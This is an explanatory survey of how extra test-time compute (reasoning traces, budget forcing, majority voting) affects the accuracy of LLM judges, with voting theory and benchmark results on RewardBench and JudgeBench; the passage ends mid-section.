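# Reasoning and test-time compute in AI judges

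## What AI judges do and how they are given more compute

An AI judge is a large language model that rates, compares or checks the outputs of other models. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, to supply the reward signal for training new models, and to pick the best of several answers to the same question. People can do this work too, but they are slower and cost more. Like other language models, judges get facts wrong and make errors of logic and arithmetic.

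One possible remedy is to spend more test-time compute on each decision. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to produce an output, as opposed to the computation used to train it. A judge can write out its reasoning before it decides, briefly or at great length. A developer can also ask the judge the same question many times and combine the answers. These methods take more time and money, and they do not always help, because further reasoning can also change a correct decision to a wrong one.

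### What a judge receives and returns

The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) represents judging as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, each C is a candidate answer, and R is the verdict. In practice, the judge's prompt also contains the original question and some instructions on what to look for.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-4 judged two answers to an arithmetic problem. The problem was to work out how much Benjamin pays for five copies of a novel at $20 each, three copies of a history book at $30 each and two copies of a philosophy book at $45 each. Candidate A answered $115 and candidate B answered $295. Both were wrong, because the total is $280. GPT-4 picked B. It first wrote that B was correct, then calculated the three subtotals correctly ($100,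 $90 and $90), but added them up to $295. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the problem without the candidate answers, it answered $280.

So GPT-4 could do the sum, but the answers it was given misled it. It also wrote out the arithmetic after stating its conclusion, so the arithmetic could not inform that conclusion.

The bookstore case is a pairwise comparison, in which the judge picks the better of two candidates or declares a tie. In single-answer scoring, the judge gives one candidate a score, from 1 to 10 in Zheng and colleagues' prompt. In correct/incorrect checking, the judge decides only whether a candidate is right. In the bookstore case it should have rejected both candidates, but the closest option the pairwise prompt gave GPT-4 was a tie. Ranking many models by pairwise comparison takes many judgments, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single-answer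 scoring takes fewer, but it can miss a small difference between two answers, and the scores may shift when developers change the judge model.

Benjamin's bill is also a checkable task, meaning that a test that doesn't depend on taste can settle whether an answer is right. Much of mathematics and programming is checkable, but writing a travel blog post about Hawaii, another of Zheng and colleagues' test questions, is not.

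### Ways to spend more compute on a verdict

The simplest method is to change the prompt. Zheng and colleagues' ordinary prompt already asked GPT-4 for a short explanation before its verdict. Their chain-of-thought prompt (an instruction to reason step by step) told GPT-4 to solve the question itself before comparing the candidate answers. They tested each prompt on ten mathematics questions, with the candidates shown in both orders, which gave 20 trials. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 6 with the chain-of-thought prompt. When they had GPT-4 solve each question separately, before it saw the candidates, and pasted that solution into the judging prompt as a reference, failures fell to 3 of 20.

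Ten questions are very few, but the result has a plausible explanation. The chain-of-thought judge often repeated a candidate's mistake in its own solution, and a judge that writes its solution without seeing the candidates cannot copy their mistakes. What a judge sees while writing may therefore matter more than how much it writes.

A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, while a non-reasoning judge gives the verdict immediately. A reasoning trace is the text a model produces while thinking. A rationale is the set of reasons a judge states for its verdict, and it can come before or after the verdict.

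Developers can also choose a judge already trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI and DeepSeek trained these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and the models produce long traces without a special prompt. For some models of this type, the user can adjust the thinking budget, which is the number of tokens (word fragments) allowed for a single trace, or an effort setting such as low, medium or high.

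Another method is to repeat the whole judgment rather than change the reasoning trace. Language models normally generate text with some randomness, so the same judge can return different verdicts on the same item. In majority voting, the developer samples several verdicts and takes the most common one. If the verdicts are numerical scores, the developer can average them instead.

In *s1*, a paper on mathematical and scientific problem solving, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) call a long reasoning trace sequential compute and a set of independent samples parallel compute. They expected sequential compute to scale better because later steps can build on earlier ones. However, an early error can also carry into later steps, whereas an error in one independent sample does not affect the others.

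Some systems add compute by adding judges. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) uses a panel of different models, and the ChatEval system has several models debate before giving a verdict. Using a panel changes the judges as well as the amount of compute, so a gain from a panel is weak evidence that any one judge benefits from thinking longer.

### Budget forcing

To study the effect of thinking length, an experimenter has to control it. Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a blunt method called budget forcing, which uses the special marker that a reasoning model produces to end its thinking. To shorten thinking, the experimenter inserts the marker once the trace reaches a limit, and the model has to give its best answer so far. To prolong thinking, the experimenter blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait" to the trace, so the model continues. In the paper's example, the model counts the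 letter r in "raspberry", arrives at two and tries to stop. After "Wait" is added, it rereads the word and arrives at three.

Muennighoff and colleagues tested budget forcing on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. It raised their model's accuracy from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems. The gains flattened at about six forced continuations, and blocking the marker too often can send the model into repetitive loops.

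*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) tested the parts of the method separately on the same 30 problems, with the original model and four others. Cutting traces short lowered accuracy in every model on which the cut could be enforced. Adding "Wait" gave inconsistent results. The original model's accuracy rose at the fourth "Wait" and dropped at the fifth, because the model switched back and forth between answers to the same problem. In repeated runs with the other four models, the first "Wait" left between 70% and 99% of answers unchanged. Wu attributes most of the apparent benefit of longer thinking in this set-up to the accuracy lost by cutting traces short.

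This makes a graph of accuracy against thinking budget hard to interpret. If the experimenter produced the short traces by cutting them off, accuracy can rise steeply with budget even though the model gains nothing by thinking past the point where it would have stopped on its own. Neither paper tested judges, so this concern applies to them only by analogy, but experimenters can cut off a judge's trace in the same way.

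### From reasoning prompts to reasoning models

Reasoning has been part of AI judging almost from the start. Zheng and colleagues' prompts used it in 2023, as did G-Eval, a method for scoring generated text. *Towards the Holographic Characteristic of LLMs for Efficient Short-text Generation* (2026) uses G-Eval to rate dialogue and describes how it works. The prompt states the task and the criteria, and the model writes a list of evaluation steps, so its reasoning is a plan for judging rather than an argument about a particular answer. The model then receives the task, criteria and steps along with the text to be scored, and returns a number from 1 to 5 for each criterion.

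In 2024, researchers explored generative verifiers, which judge correctness by generating text, often reasoning followed by "yes" or "no". Reasoning models came into use as judges in 2025. The updated version of Li and colleagues' survey also lists several projects from that year that train judges by reinforcement learning, rewarding reasoning traces that end in a correct verdict.

### The main benchmarks and their scores

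A judge benchmark is a set of items with known labels, and verdict accuracy is the share of verdicts that match those labels. Three benchmarks appear repeatedly in the literature on judge compute.

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built *RewardBench* for reward models, which are trained to output a number for the quality of an answer, but researchers also use it for judges that write text. Each prompt comes with one better and one worse answer. Some items pair correct code with buggy code, and others pair a proper refusal with a harmful reply. The benchmark has since become easy in places, with the strongest models reaching about 97% on its reasoning items.

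*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the original RewardBench test harder by placing one right answer among three wrong ones and by collecting mostly new prompts from real users. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. One of its six domains, Ties, contains questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model has to score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) asks its judges to pick the best of four answers. It drops Ties, which does not fit that format, and reports an average of three runs. RewardBench 2 scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

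Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* from difficult exam, puzzle, mathematics and programming questions with known answers. They sampled several answers to each question from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and kept the questions it answered correctly only some of the time. They then paired correct answers with incorrect ones. Both answers in a pair come from the same model and have much the same style, so the judge has few superficial clues about which is correct.

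| Benchmark | Items | Contents | Candidates per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 | Chat 358, Chat Hard 456, Safety 740, Reasoning 1,431 | 2 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | Factuality 475, Precise Instruction Following 160, Math 183, Safety 450, Focus 495, Ties 102 | 4, except in Ties |
| JudgeBench | 350 | Knowledge 154, Reasoning 98, Mathematics 56, Coding 42 | 2, shown in both orders |

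JudgeBench shows each pair in both orders because judges tend to favour an answer for its position. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers, its verdict stayed the same after the order was swapped only 65% of the time. Tan and colleagues count a pair as correct if the judge picks the right answer in both orders, or picks it once and calls a tie once. Contradictory verdicts count as wrong. The scores are easy to misread because the chance level depends on how a judge guesses. Tan and colleagues use a chance level of 50%, which fits a judge that guesses once per pair and keeps that guess in both orders, but a judge that flipped a coin for each order would get only 25%.

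With the same prompt, GPT-4o scored 56.6% on JudgeBench, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 70.6% at low effort, 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high. The ten-point rise from low to high effort is clearer evidence of the effect of more thinking, because only the thinking budget changes. GPT-4o and o3-mini also differ in ways other than reasoning, and GPT-4o was judging hard pairs made from its own answers, which can lower a judge's score substantially. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored 64.3% on the pairs from GPT-4o and 44.8% on pairs made from its own answers, although other judges also scored somewhat lower on the Claude pairs.

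Open-ended questions often have no correct answer to match, so researchers report agreement between judges instead. Zheng and colleagues define agreement between two types of judge, such as GPT-4 and human experts, as the probability that a randomly chosen judge of each type will give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. Those figures exclude ties and verdicts that changed when the answers were shown in a different order. When both were included and counted as ties, agreement on the first question of each conversation fell to 66% between GPT-4 and the experts and 63% among the experts, compared with 33% expected by chance.

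### Why a label is only a stand-in for the truth

Accuracy and agreement measure whether a verdict matches a reference, not whether it is right. One test in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, for instance, explicitly treats crowd votes as ground truth. Tan and colleagues object that on hard questions people may prefer a longer or more plausible answer to the correct one. A judge that reasons its way to the correct answer is then marked wrong. People also disagree with one another, which Lambert and colleagues say limits accuracy on some older preference sets to 60% to 70%. When Zheng and colleagues showed experts a GPT-4 verdict that differed from their own, the experts were willing to change their vote in 34% of cases.

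Labels for checkable tasks are more reliable, but they can still be wrong. The automatic checkers behind JudgeBench rejected some correct solutions over their formatting, so Tan and colleagues also had a language model grade every answer and dropped the cases where it disagreed with the checkers. Checking only the final answer also passes solutions that reach it by bad reasoning. For the Factuality part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had two language models label each answer and kept only the answers on which both agreed. They spot-checked the results, but an error shared by both models could still enter the benchmark, and a judge that made the same error would be marked correct.

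Even if a benchmark's labels were perfect, accuracy on it might not carry over to the judge's actual job. Malik and colleagues tested this with 113 reward models in best-of-N selection, where a system generates N candidate answers (16 in their case) and keeps the one with the highest rating. Benchmark score and final performance correlated at 0.87. The link was much weaker when they used reward models to train another model. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similar results. Top-scoring reward models often failed to help when the researchers had built them from a different starting model than the one being trained, even if both starting models descended from the same base model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training. These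 findings are about reward models, most of which write no reasoning, but they suggest that a gain in verdict accuracy better predicts how well a judge will choose among finished answers than how well it will train a new model.

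## Theory: what voting and longer thinking can add

Verdict accuracy is an average over many items, and the benefit of extra compute depends on how a judge's mistakes are spread across them. Let p be the probability that one sampled verdict on a given item is right. A judge might have a p of 0.95 on one item and 0.4 on another, where it is wrong more often than right. Voting combines several verdicts without changing p, while longer thinking can change p because it changes how the judge reaches each verdict.

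### The majority-vote formula

Suppose a judge gives k verdicts on one item, where k is odd and each verdict is either right or wrong. Each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right when at least (k + 1)/2 of the verdicts are right, which happens with probability

Σ C(k, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over j from (k + 1)/2 to k.

Here C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the k verdicts are correct. For three votes the sum simplifies to 3p² − 2p³, so voting raises the chance of a correct verdict from 0.6 to 0.648 on an item with p = 0.6 and lowers it from 0.4 to 0.352 on an item with p = 0.4.

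Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gives the exact effect of adding two more votes. They can change the outcome only when the existing majority rests on a single vote. If the right answer is one vote behind, two right votes rescue it, and if it is one vote ahead, two wrong votes overturn it. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives the change in going from 2n + 1 votes to 2n + 3:

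C(2n + 1, n + 1) · [p(1 − p)]ⁿ⁺¹ · (2p − 1).

Only the last factor can be negative. Extra votes therefore help when p is above 0.5, hurt when p is below it, and do nothing at 0.5. They also do nothing when p is 0 or 1, because the judge then always gives the same verdict. If a coin flip settles ties, an even number of votes is no better than the odd number before it, so a fourth vote adds nothing unless there is also a fifth.

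### A mixed set of items

Real benchmarks contain items of both kinds. A judge might have p = 0.95 on 80% of items and p = 0.4 on the other 20%, which averages to 0.84. The last row of the table gives the accuracy of a different judge, which has p = 0.84 on every item.

| Votes per item | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items with p = 0.95 | 95.0% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100% |
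| Items with p = 0.4 | 40.0% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% | 0% |
| All items, mixed 80/20 | 84.0% | 86.5% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 80% |
| All items, if p = 0.84 throughout | 84.0% | 93.1% | 96.8% | 99.3% | 100% |

Going from one vote to three raises overall accuracy by 3.4 points through gains on the easy items and lowers it by 1.0 through losses on the hard ones. Going from three to five adds only 0.5, because the judge already gets nearly all the easy items right, and subtracts 0.7. Beyond five votes, the losses continue to exceed the gains. As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches the share of items with p above 0.5 (plus half of any items at exactly 0.5). Here that share is 80%, which is lower than the accuracy of a single vote.

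Voting removes noise, but when a judge is usually wrong on an item, more votes make the wrong verdict more likely. On a hard item in this example, a single verdict is right 40% of the time, while a large enough vote is almost never right. The effect of adding votes cannot be predicted from average accuracy alone. Liu constructs five sets of items that all start at 75% accuracy. As votes increase, accuracy stays flat on one set, falls quickly on another, rises slowly on a third, rises and then falls on a fourth, and dips before passing its starting point on the fifth.

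The explanation based on easy and hard items comes from *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024), which also proposed estimating the best number of calls from a small sample of questions. For judges, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the gain from voting came within three to five votes.

### Why repeated verdicts carry less information than they seem to

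The last row of the table shows what a developer would forecast from average accuracy alone. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested that forecast on two sets of pairwise comparisons and found that it missed the accuracy of the actual votes by a median of 7.8 percentage points on one set and 9.3 on the other. When they let p vary across items, with a spread set by how strongly a judge's errors on the same item correlate, the median miss fell to 0.8 and 0.4 points. They estimated the correlation from the same votes, so the result shows a good fit and doesn't test prediction, but it supports the idea that the simple forecast misses because it ignores differences between items.

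For judges from the Qwen3 family, the correlations ranged from 0.94 to 0.97 on the first set. A correlation of 1 would mean that a judge gets each item either right every time or wrong every time, so these judges have almost no noise for voting to remove.

Using different judges helps less than their number suggests, because they share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, those ten judges provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)). The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies.

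Consistent error also limits judges that compare whole systems by pooling verdicts over many items. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) examines 23 pairs of systems for which human votes settled on a preferred system. Verdicts from the judge Claude Opus 5.5 did not settle on the same system as the human votes for 8 pairs at any sample size tested, and those from GPT-6 Luna did not for 16. In some of these cases the judge's verdicts favoured the other system, and in others they were too evenly split for the available sample to show a preference. More verdicts could resolve the close cases but would not correct a preference for the wrong system.

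### Bounding the curve with two verdicts per item

A developer cannot observe p directly, and estimating it for every item would take many calls. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that two calls per item on a labelled set are enough to bound the curve.

The share of calls that return the right verdict estimates μ, the average of p. The share of items on which both verdicts are right estimates ν, the average of p². In the 80/20 example, μ is 0.84 and ν is 0.754. Both verdicts are wrong on 7.4% of items, and the two disagree on the remaining 17.2%. A judge that was always right on 84% of items and always wrong on the rest would have the same μ but would never disagree with itself, so voting would not make it more accurate.

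Averaged over items, three-vote accuracy is 3ν minus twice the average of p³. Only the last quantity is unknown, and because p lies between 0 and 1, μ and ν confine it to a range. Three-vote accuracy must then lie between

ν + 2(μ − ν)²/(1 − μ) and 3ν − 2ν²/μ.

For the example, this puts three-vote accuracy between 84.6% and 90.8%, and the true figure is 86.5%. The lower limit exceeds one-vote accuracy exactly when disagreements are more than twice as common as double errors. In the example, the disagreement rate is 17.2% and the double-error rate is 7.4%, so three votes must help whatever the mix of items. Three votes can raise or lower accuracy by at most half the disagreement rate.

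For larger numbers of votes, Liu proves that the best and worst cases need at most three distinct values of p, so a computer can find the limits on accuracy for any number of them. In the example, accuracy with unlimited votes could be anywhere from 70.5% to 100%. Two calls per item are enough there to establish that three votes would raise accuracy, but not whether a hundred would raise or lower it. More calls per item can narrow the limits, since J calls per item determine the accuracy curve up to J votes. Labelling more items only reduces sampling error.

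Liu tested the method on two yes/no tasks: judging whether two questions are duplicates and whether a sentence answers a question. In two settings chosen in advance, the two-call data implied gains of at least 0.70 and 0.72 points from three votes. When Liu collected third calls on 1,024 items in each setting, the observed gains were 3.22 and 4.65 points, well above the guaranteed minimums.

Both settings used a high temperature, which makes a model's output more random. For one Llama model, the gain from five votes was −0.06 points at a temperature of 0.2 and +2.57 points at 2.0, but a single verdict was also less accurate at the higher temperature. A large gain from voting can therefore come partly from recovering accuracy lost to noise that the developer added.

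### How longer thinking changes p

Adding votes does not help on an item where p is exactly 0.5. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) constructs a task where short reasoning leaves a model at p = 0.5 and long reasoning solves the problem. The model receives a shuffled list of links between points and must say which of two endpoints connects to a starting point. In the simplest version, the links form two separate paths of length L. The paper models reasoning as a series of lookups, each revealing the neighbours of one point. An algorithm can always answer correctly with L − 1 lookups, but with (L − 2)/2 or fewer its chance of being right is exactly one half, and a majority vote over such attempts has the same chance.

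They also prove a version for transformers, the type of network behind language models, under an unproven assumption from complexity theory. One chain of reasoning whose length grows with the problem's size can solve the task, while a majority vote over a great many chains of fixed length stays close to 50% accuracy. In a harder version, short attempts do slightly better than chance, but the number of votes needed grows exponentially with the problem's size. Amplifying a small advantage takes many votes. At p = 0.51, for example, it takes about 460 to reach an accuracy of two thirds.

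These results concern tasks in which each step depends on the previous one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an experiment on long sequences of simple operations. Voting over answers from a model that did not reason, using as many tokens as a reasoning run, improved accuracy slightly, but reasoning was much more accurate. The same may be true for a judge that must trace a long calculation, although neither paper tested judges.

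Longer thinking can also lower p. One explanation is that errors accumulate. If every step depends on the last and each is right 99% of the time, a chain of 100 steps is free of errors only 37% of the time. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) summarises earlier work that uses error accumulation to explain why accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. The paper itself proposes limits on the model's attention as a complementary cause.

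*An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) studies a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model estimates the coefficients of a linear equation from examples, and each reasoning step applies the same learned correction to the current estimate. Each step therefore multiplies the remaining error by a fixed matrix. In one dimension, a multiplier of 0.5 leaves 0.1% of the error after ten steps, while a multiplier of 1.1 makes the error 2.6 times as large.

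The effect of extra steps depends on training and on the information in the prompt. If the model trained on too few different tasks, extra steps eventually amplify its errors. If training was varied enough but the prompt contains too few examples, the error levels off above zero. If both are sufficient, the error shrinks towards zero. A judge's reasoning is far less regular than this, but the theory shows that extra steps can do harm even when the test problems resemble the training problems.

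Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, attribute the decline in accuracy to growing randomness instead. They used budget forcing to prolong the reasoning of small models on mathematics problems. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. In their explanation, answers scatter around a typical value that may be off target. A little more scatter makes some answers hit the target, but a lot more makes most of them miss. The models' answers did become more varied as thinking continued, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove that variety caused the decline.

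The explanation does not apply well to a verdict with two options. Adding coin-flip randomness to such a verdict pulls p towards 0.5 from either side, so it can correct a few consistently wrong items but cannot raise p above 0.5 for any of them.

Ghosal and colleagues also found that splitting a budget of 16,000 tokens across several separate traces and taking a majority vote gave up to 22% higher accuracy than prolonging one trace. This is compatible with Mirtaheri and colleagues, because splitting the budget makes sense when a short trace already puts p above 0.5 on most items. Otherwise, a longer trace is worth the extra tokens.

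### When weak criticism can amplify a weak model

A judge can also intervene while another model is still working. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, ask when repeated, unreliable criticism can make a weak model reliable. In their scheme, the model builds a solution in steps and proposes k candidates for each step. A critic checks each candidate m times and eliminates it after a single rejection. A comparator then votes r times on each pair of survivors, and the system takes the candidate that wins the most pairings. A step counts as good if it brings the solution closer to completion and keeps a correct completion possible.

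The guarantee needs four assumptions:

- Each proposed step is good with probability at least α.
- The critic never rejects a good step and rejects a bad one with probability at least β.
- The comparator prefers a good step to a bad one with probability at least ½ + σ, where σ is above zero.
- Repeated calls on the same candidates err independently, and separate proposals are independent too.

The chance of failing at one step is then at most

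(1 − α)ᵏ + k² · (1 − β)ᵐ · e^(−2rσ²).

The first term is the chance that no good step appears among the candidates, and the second bounds the chance of choosing a bad step even when a good one is available. Suppose half of all proposals are good, the model makes eight, and the critic has only a 20% chance of catching a bad step on each check but checks 40 times. The bound is then about 1.2% per step, even if the comparator contributes nothing. Over a ten-step solution, the bound on the chance of failure is ten times that, or about 12%.

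Much of this depends on the critic never rejecting a good step. If it rejects 1% of good steps, the extended version of the bound grows by m times 1%, or 40 percentage points in this example. The comparator's advantage must also hold at every step the system might reach. In the 80/20 example, it would fail on a fifth of the items, where repetition makes the wrong choice more likely to win.

More proposals cannot create an advantage over chance where there is none. If a model proposes a hundred possible steps equally often and one of them is bad, its proposals carry no information about which one to avoid, even though the other 99 are good. Better information can help. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues gave a comparator access to the code repository behind a set of software fixes, its advantage over chance rose from 4 to 9 percentage points. The share of tasks solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%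 with the same candidate fixes.

The critic is also assumed to recognise a bad step, which requires more than the ability to check a finished answer. For example, a completed Sudoku grid is quick to check. But a digit entered early can make the puzzle impossible to finish even if it breaks no rule at the time, and discovering this may require solving much of the puzzle.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove the point with logical formulas. They turn any formula ψ into a new one, "x or ψ". Setting x to true satisfies the new formula, and anyone can check a complete assignment by substituting the values. If the first step instead sets x to false, that step is bad exactly when no assignment satisfies ψ, and determining this is a standard hard problem in computer science. An efficient critic that never rejected good steps and caught bad ones at a useful rate would give a fast randomised method for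 problems that most theorists believe have no such method.

This is a worst-case result, and a bad step here means one that rules out success. Many faults are easier to find. In the bookstore problem, a judge can detect that $100, $90 and $90 do not add up to $295 by checking one line. Steps with no visible mistake, such as an unpromising approach to a proof, are harder to judge because a critic may have to work out the rest of the solution to know whether the step was wrong.

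## Controlled comparisons: the same judge with and without reasoning

Comparing two separate models, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. A hybrid model gives a cleaner test because it can answer with or without first writing a reasoning trace, using the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). In Alibaba's Qwen3 hybrid models, the experimenter turns reasoning on or off with a single setting in the software that formats the prompt. The model's size, architecture and stored knowledge stay the same.

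Switching reasoning on or off in the same judge still leaves some things uncontrolled. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, point out that developers of open models usually teach reasoning on problems with checkable answers and don't train specifically for judging. A gain from switching reasoning on may therefore reflect that training as well as the extra tokens. Experimenters also change other settings along with the mode. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, used a temperature of 0.6 with thinking and 0.7 without, as Qwen3's developers recommend. Zhang and colleagues kept the temperature fixed but asked for "a short explanation" in one mode and "an explanation" in the other.

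The baseline judges in both studies wrote some text before giving a verdict. Zhang and colleagues' prompt asked for an explanation in both modes. In Jayarao and colleagues' study, the largest judge without thinking used about 30% as much computation for writing as for reading when it judged mathematics and code, far more than a bare verdict needs. Both studies therefore measure what a long reasoning trace adds to a judge that already writes a brief explanation.

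### Results on RewardBench

Jayarao and colleagues tested Qwen3 judges with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on RewardBench, showing them every pair in both orders. They also tried several ways to improve the non-thinking judge. The table gives accuracy in percent for the 4B judge. The mean is the unweighted average of the four categories, and compute is relative to the non-thinking judge.

| 4B judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Mean | Compute |
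|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without thinking | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| + several verdicts combined | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| + seven worked examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| + rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| + reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| With thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

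Thinking raised the mean by 10.5 points, and about 90% of the gain came from two categories. Accuracy rose by 19.0 points on Reasoning, which consists of mathematics and code, and by 18.7 on Chat Hard. Chat Hard includes fluent but wrong answers and good answers to a question slightly different from the one the user asked, so a judge has to check details. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points on Safety and by only 1.0 on ordinary Chat, where the judge was already right on 95% of items.

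These are net figures, and thinking also made some verdicts worse. On Chat Hard, it corrected a wrong verdict on 22.5% of items and changed a right one to wrong on 4.0%. On Safety, the rates were 6.2% and 2.7%. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because two runs of the same mode would also sometimes disagree.

The pattern held in other languages. On a fifth of the items in M-RewardBench, a translated version of the benchmark, thinking raised the 4B judge's average accuracy across 23 languages from 75.6% to 84.5%. Accuracy rose in every language. The gain was again largest on Reasoning (20.3 points), while ordinary Chat stayed at 94%. In simplified Chinese, Chat accuracy fell from 96.3% to 85.2%, though the sample for any one language and category was small.

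Thinking helped the 0.6B judge in two categories but did not make up for its lack of ability in two others. Its accuracy rose from 64.0% to 83.0% on Chat and from 51.5% to 70.3% on Reasoning, but stayed below 50% on Chat Hard (44.5% to 46.6%) and Safety (47.8% to 48.1%), which Jayarao and colleagues describe as worse than random. Part of the shortfall may come from formatting, because with thinking on, the judge failed to state a verdict in the required form on 7.0% of Chat Hard items and 4.3% of Safety items. If the researchers scored those as errors, the verdicts it did give were right about half the time, which is chance level.

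### What the extra thinking costs

The compute ratio of 1.8 is low because it includes reading the question and both candidates, which takes the same compute in both modes and accounts for most of the baseline's total. If only generated text is counted, thinking multiplied the 4B judge's compute by about 3.6 on Safety and 7.3 on Reasoning. Zhang and colleagues count generated tokens and report a ratio of 6.25 for a judge of the same size, so the two studies roughly agree when both use this measure.

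Generated tokens also matter more in practice than their share of the computation suggests, because a model processes a prompt in parallel but generates one token at a time, and commercial services usually charge more for output than for input. Jayarao and colleagues calculated their figures from a formula and list the same figure for processing the prompt for all three sizes of judge, which cannot be right in absolute terms. Only the ratios within one model are therefore informative.

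### Other ways to improve the judge

Combining several verdicts tripled the compute and added 0.9 points to the mean. Yang, Hou and Yang measured high error correlations for Qwen3 judges, which would lead us to expect a small gain like this.

Seven worked examples, each with a question, two answers and the right verdict, added 4.5 points but took 8.2 times the compute because the judge had to read them again for every item. Real use would probably take less compute, since a server can process the examples once and reuse the result if the same ones come before every item.

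A reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet added 6.2 points at 1.4 times the judge's compute, not counting the compute used to run Claude. Even without a reference, the judge with thinking scored ten points higher on Reasoning. But when the prompt includes a reference, thinking can lower a judge's score on mathematics.

Safety was the exception to the general ranking. Examples, a reference and a rubric (a list of criteria for the judge to apply) each beat thinking there, and the rubric did best, at 95.3% against 87.7% for thinking. Jayarao and colleagues explain that judging safety means applying a policy, which a judge can read in a rubric but has to guess when reasoning without one. This is plausible, but the comparison favoured the rubric because the researchers wrote a separate one for each subset of the benchmark. The rubric for dangerous requests begins by stating that the correct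 behaviour is to refuse. A judge working on unsorted requests would have to decide for itself whether a refusal was right.

The advantage also depended on the size of the judge. The rubric raised the 1.7B judge's Safety accuracy from 71.6% to 84.5%, while thinking left it almost unchanged at 71.7%. The rubric lowered the 0.6B judge's accuracy from 47.8% to 44.0%. The main results include thinking only with the plain prompt, so they don't show whether a rubric and thinking would do better together.

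### Resistance to biasing cues

Irrelevant information can also sway a judge. Jayarao and colleagues tested this by adding irrelevant cues to 1,000 RewardBench items. One cue was a claim that 90% of people preferred a particular answer. Others attributed an answer to ChatGPT or a human expert, mentioned the writer's social group, or described the writer's volunteer work at an animal shelter. In further tests, they swapped the order of the answers or had another model pad out the worse one. They measured consistency, the share of verdicts that stayed the same.

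For the 4B judge, thinking raised average consistency over the six tests from about 85% to 91%. It rose from 83.4% to 91.3% when the order changed, from 86.6% to 91.8% with the claim about popular opinion, and from 73.9% to 83.5% with the padded answers. On Chat Hard items with a named author, however, consistency fell from 85.7% to 83.7%.

A judge can be consistent but often wrong, for example if it always prefers the longer answer. In this experiment, consistency and accuracy probably both rose because a judge that has checked the arithmetic and found an error relies less on other people's opinions or the author's name.

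### Checking an answer and knowing one

Zhang and colleagues tested the 1.7B, 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3 on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. They presented every item as a choice between two answers, even on RewardBench 2, which normally offers four. On all three benchmarks, the largest gains per token were in mathematics and code. Gains on safety and knowledge questions were small, and accuracy sometimes fell.

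Three kinds of case illustrate the difference. The first is a mathematics item from JudgeBench that required counting how many times 7 divides a large product. The non-reasoning judge chose candidate B because its explanation was more detailed. The reasoning judge calculated ⌊50/7⌋ + ⌊50/49⌋ = 7 + 1 = 8, where the brackets mean rounding down. It found that B had miscounted the contribution of 49, which contains the factor 7 twice, and correctly chose A.

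Reasoning didn't help the judge compare two answers to the question of why Mars looks red. One answer correctly named iron oxide, and the other named copper oxide. The judge caught the mistake both with and without reasoning, so reasoning only used more compute.

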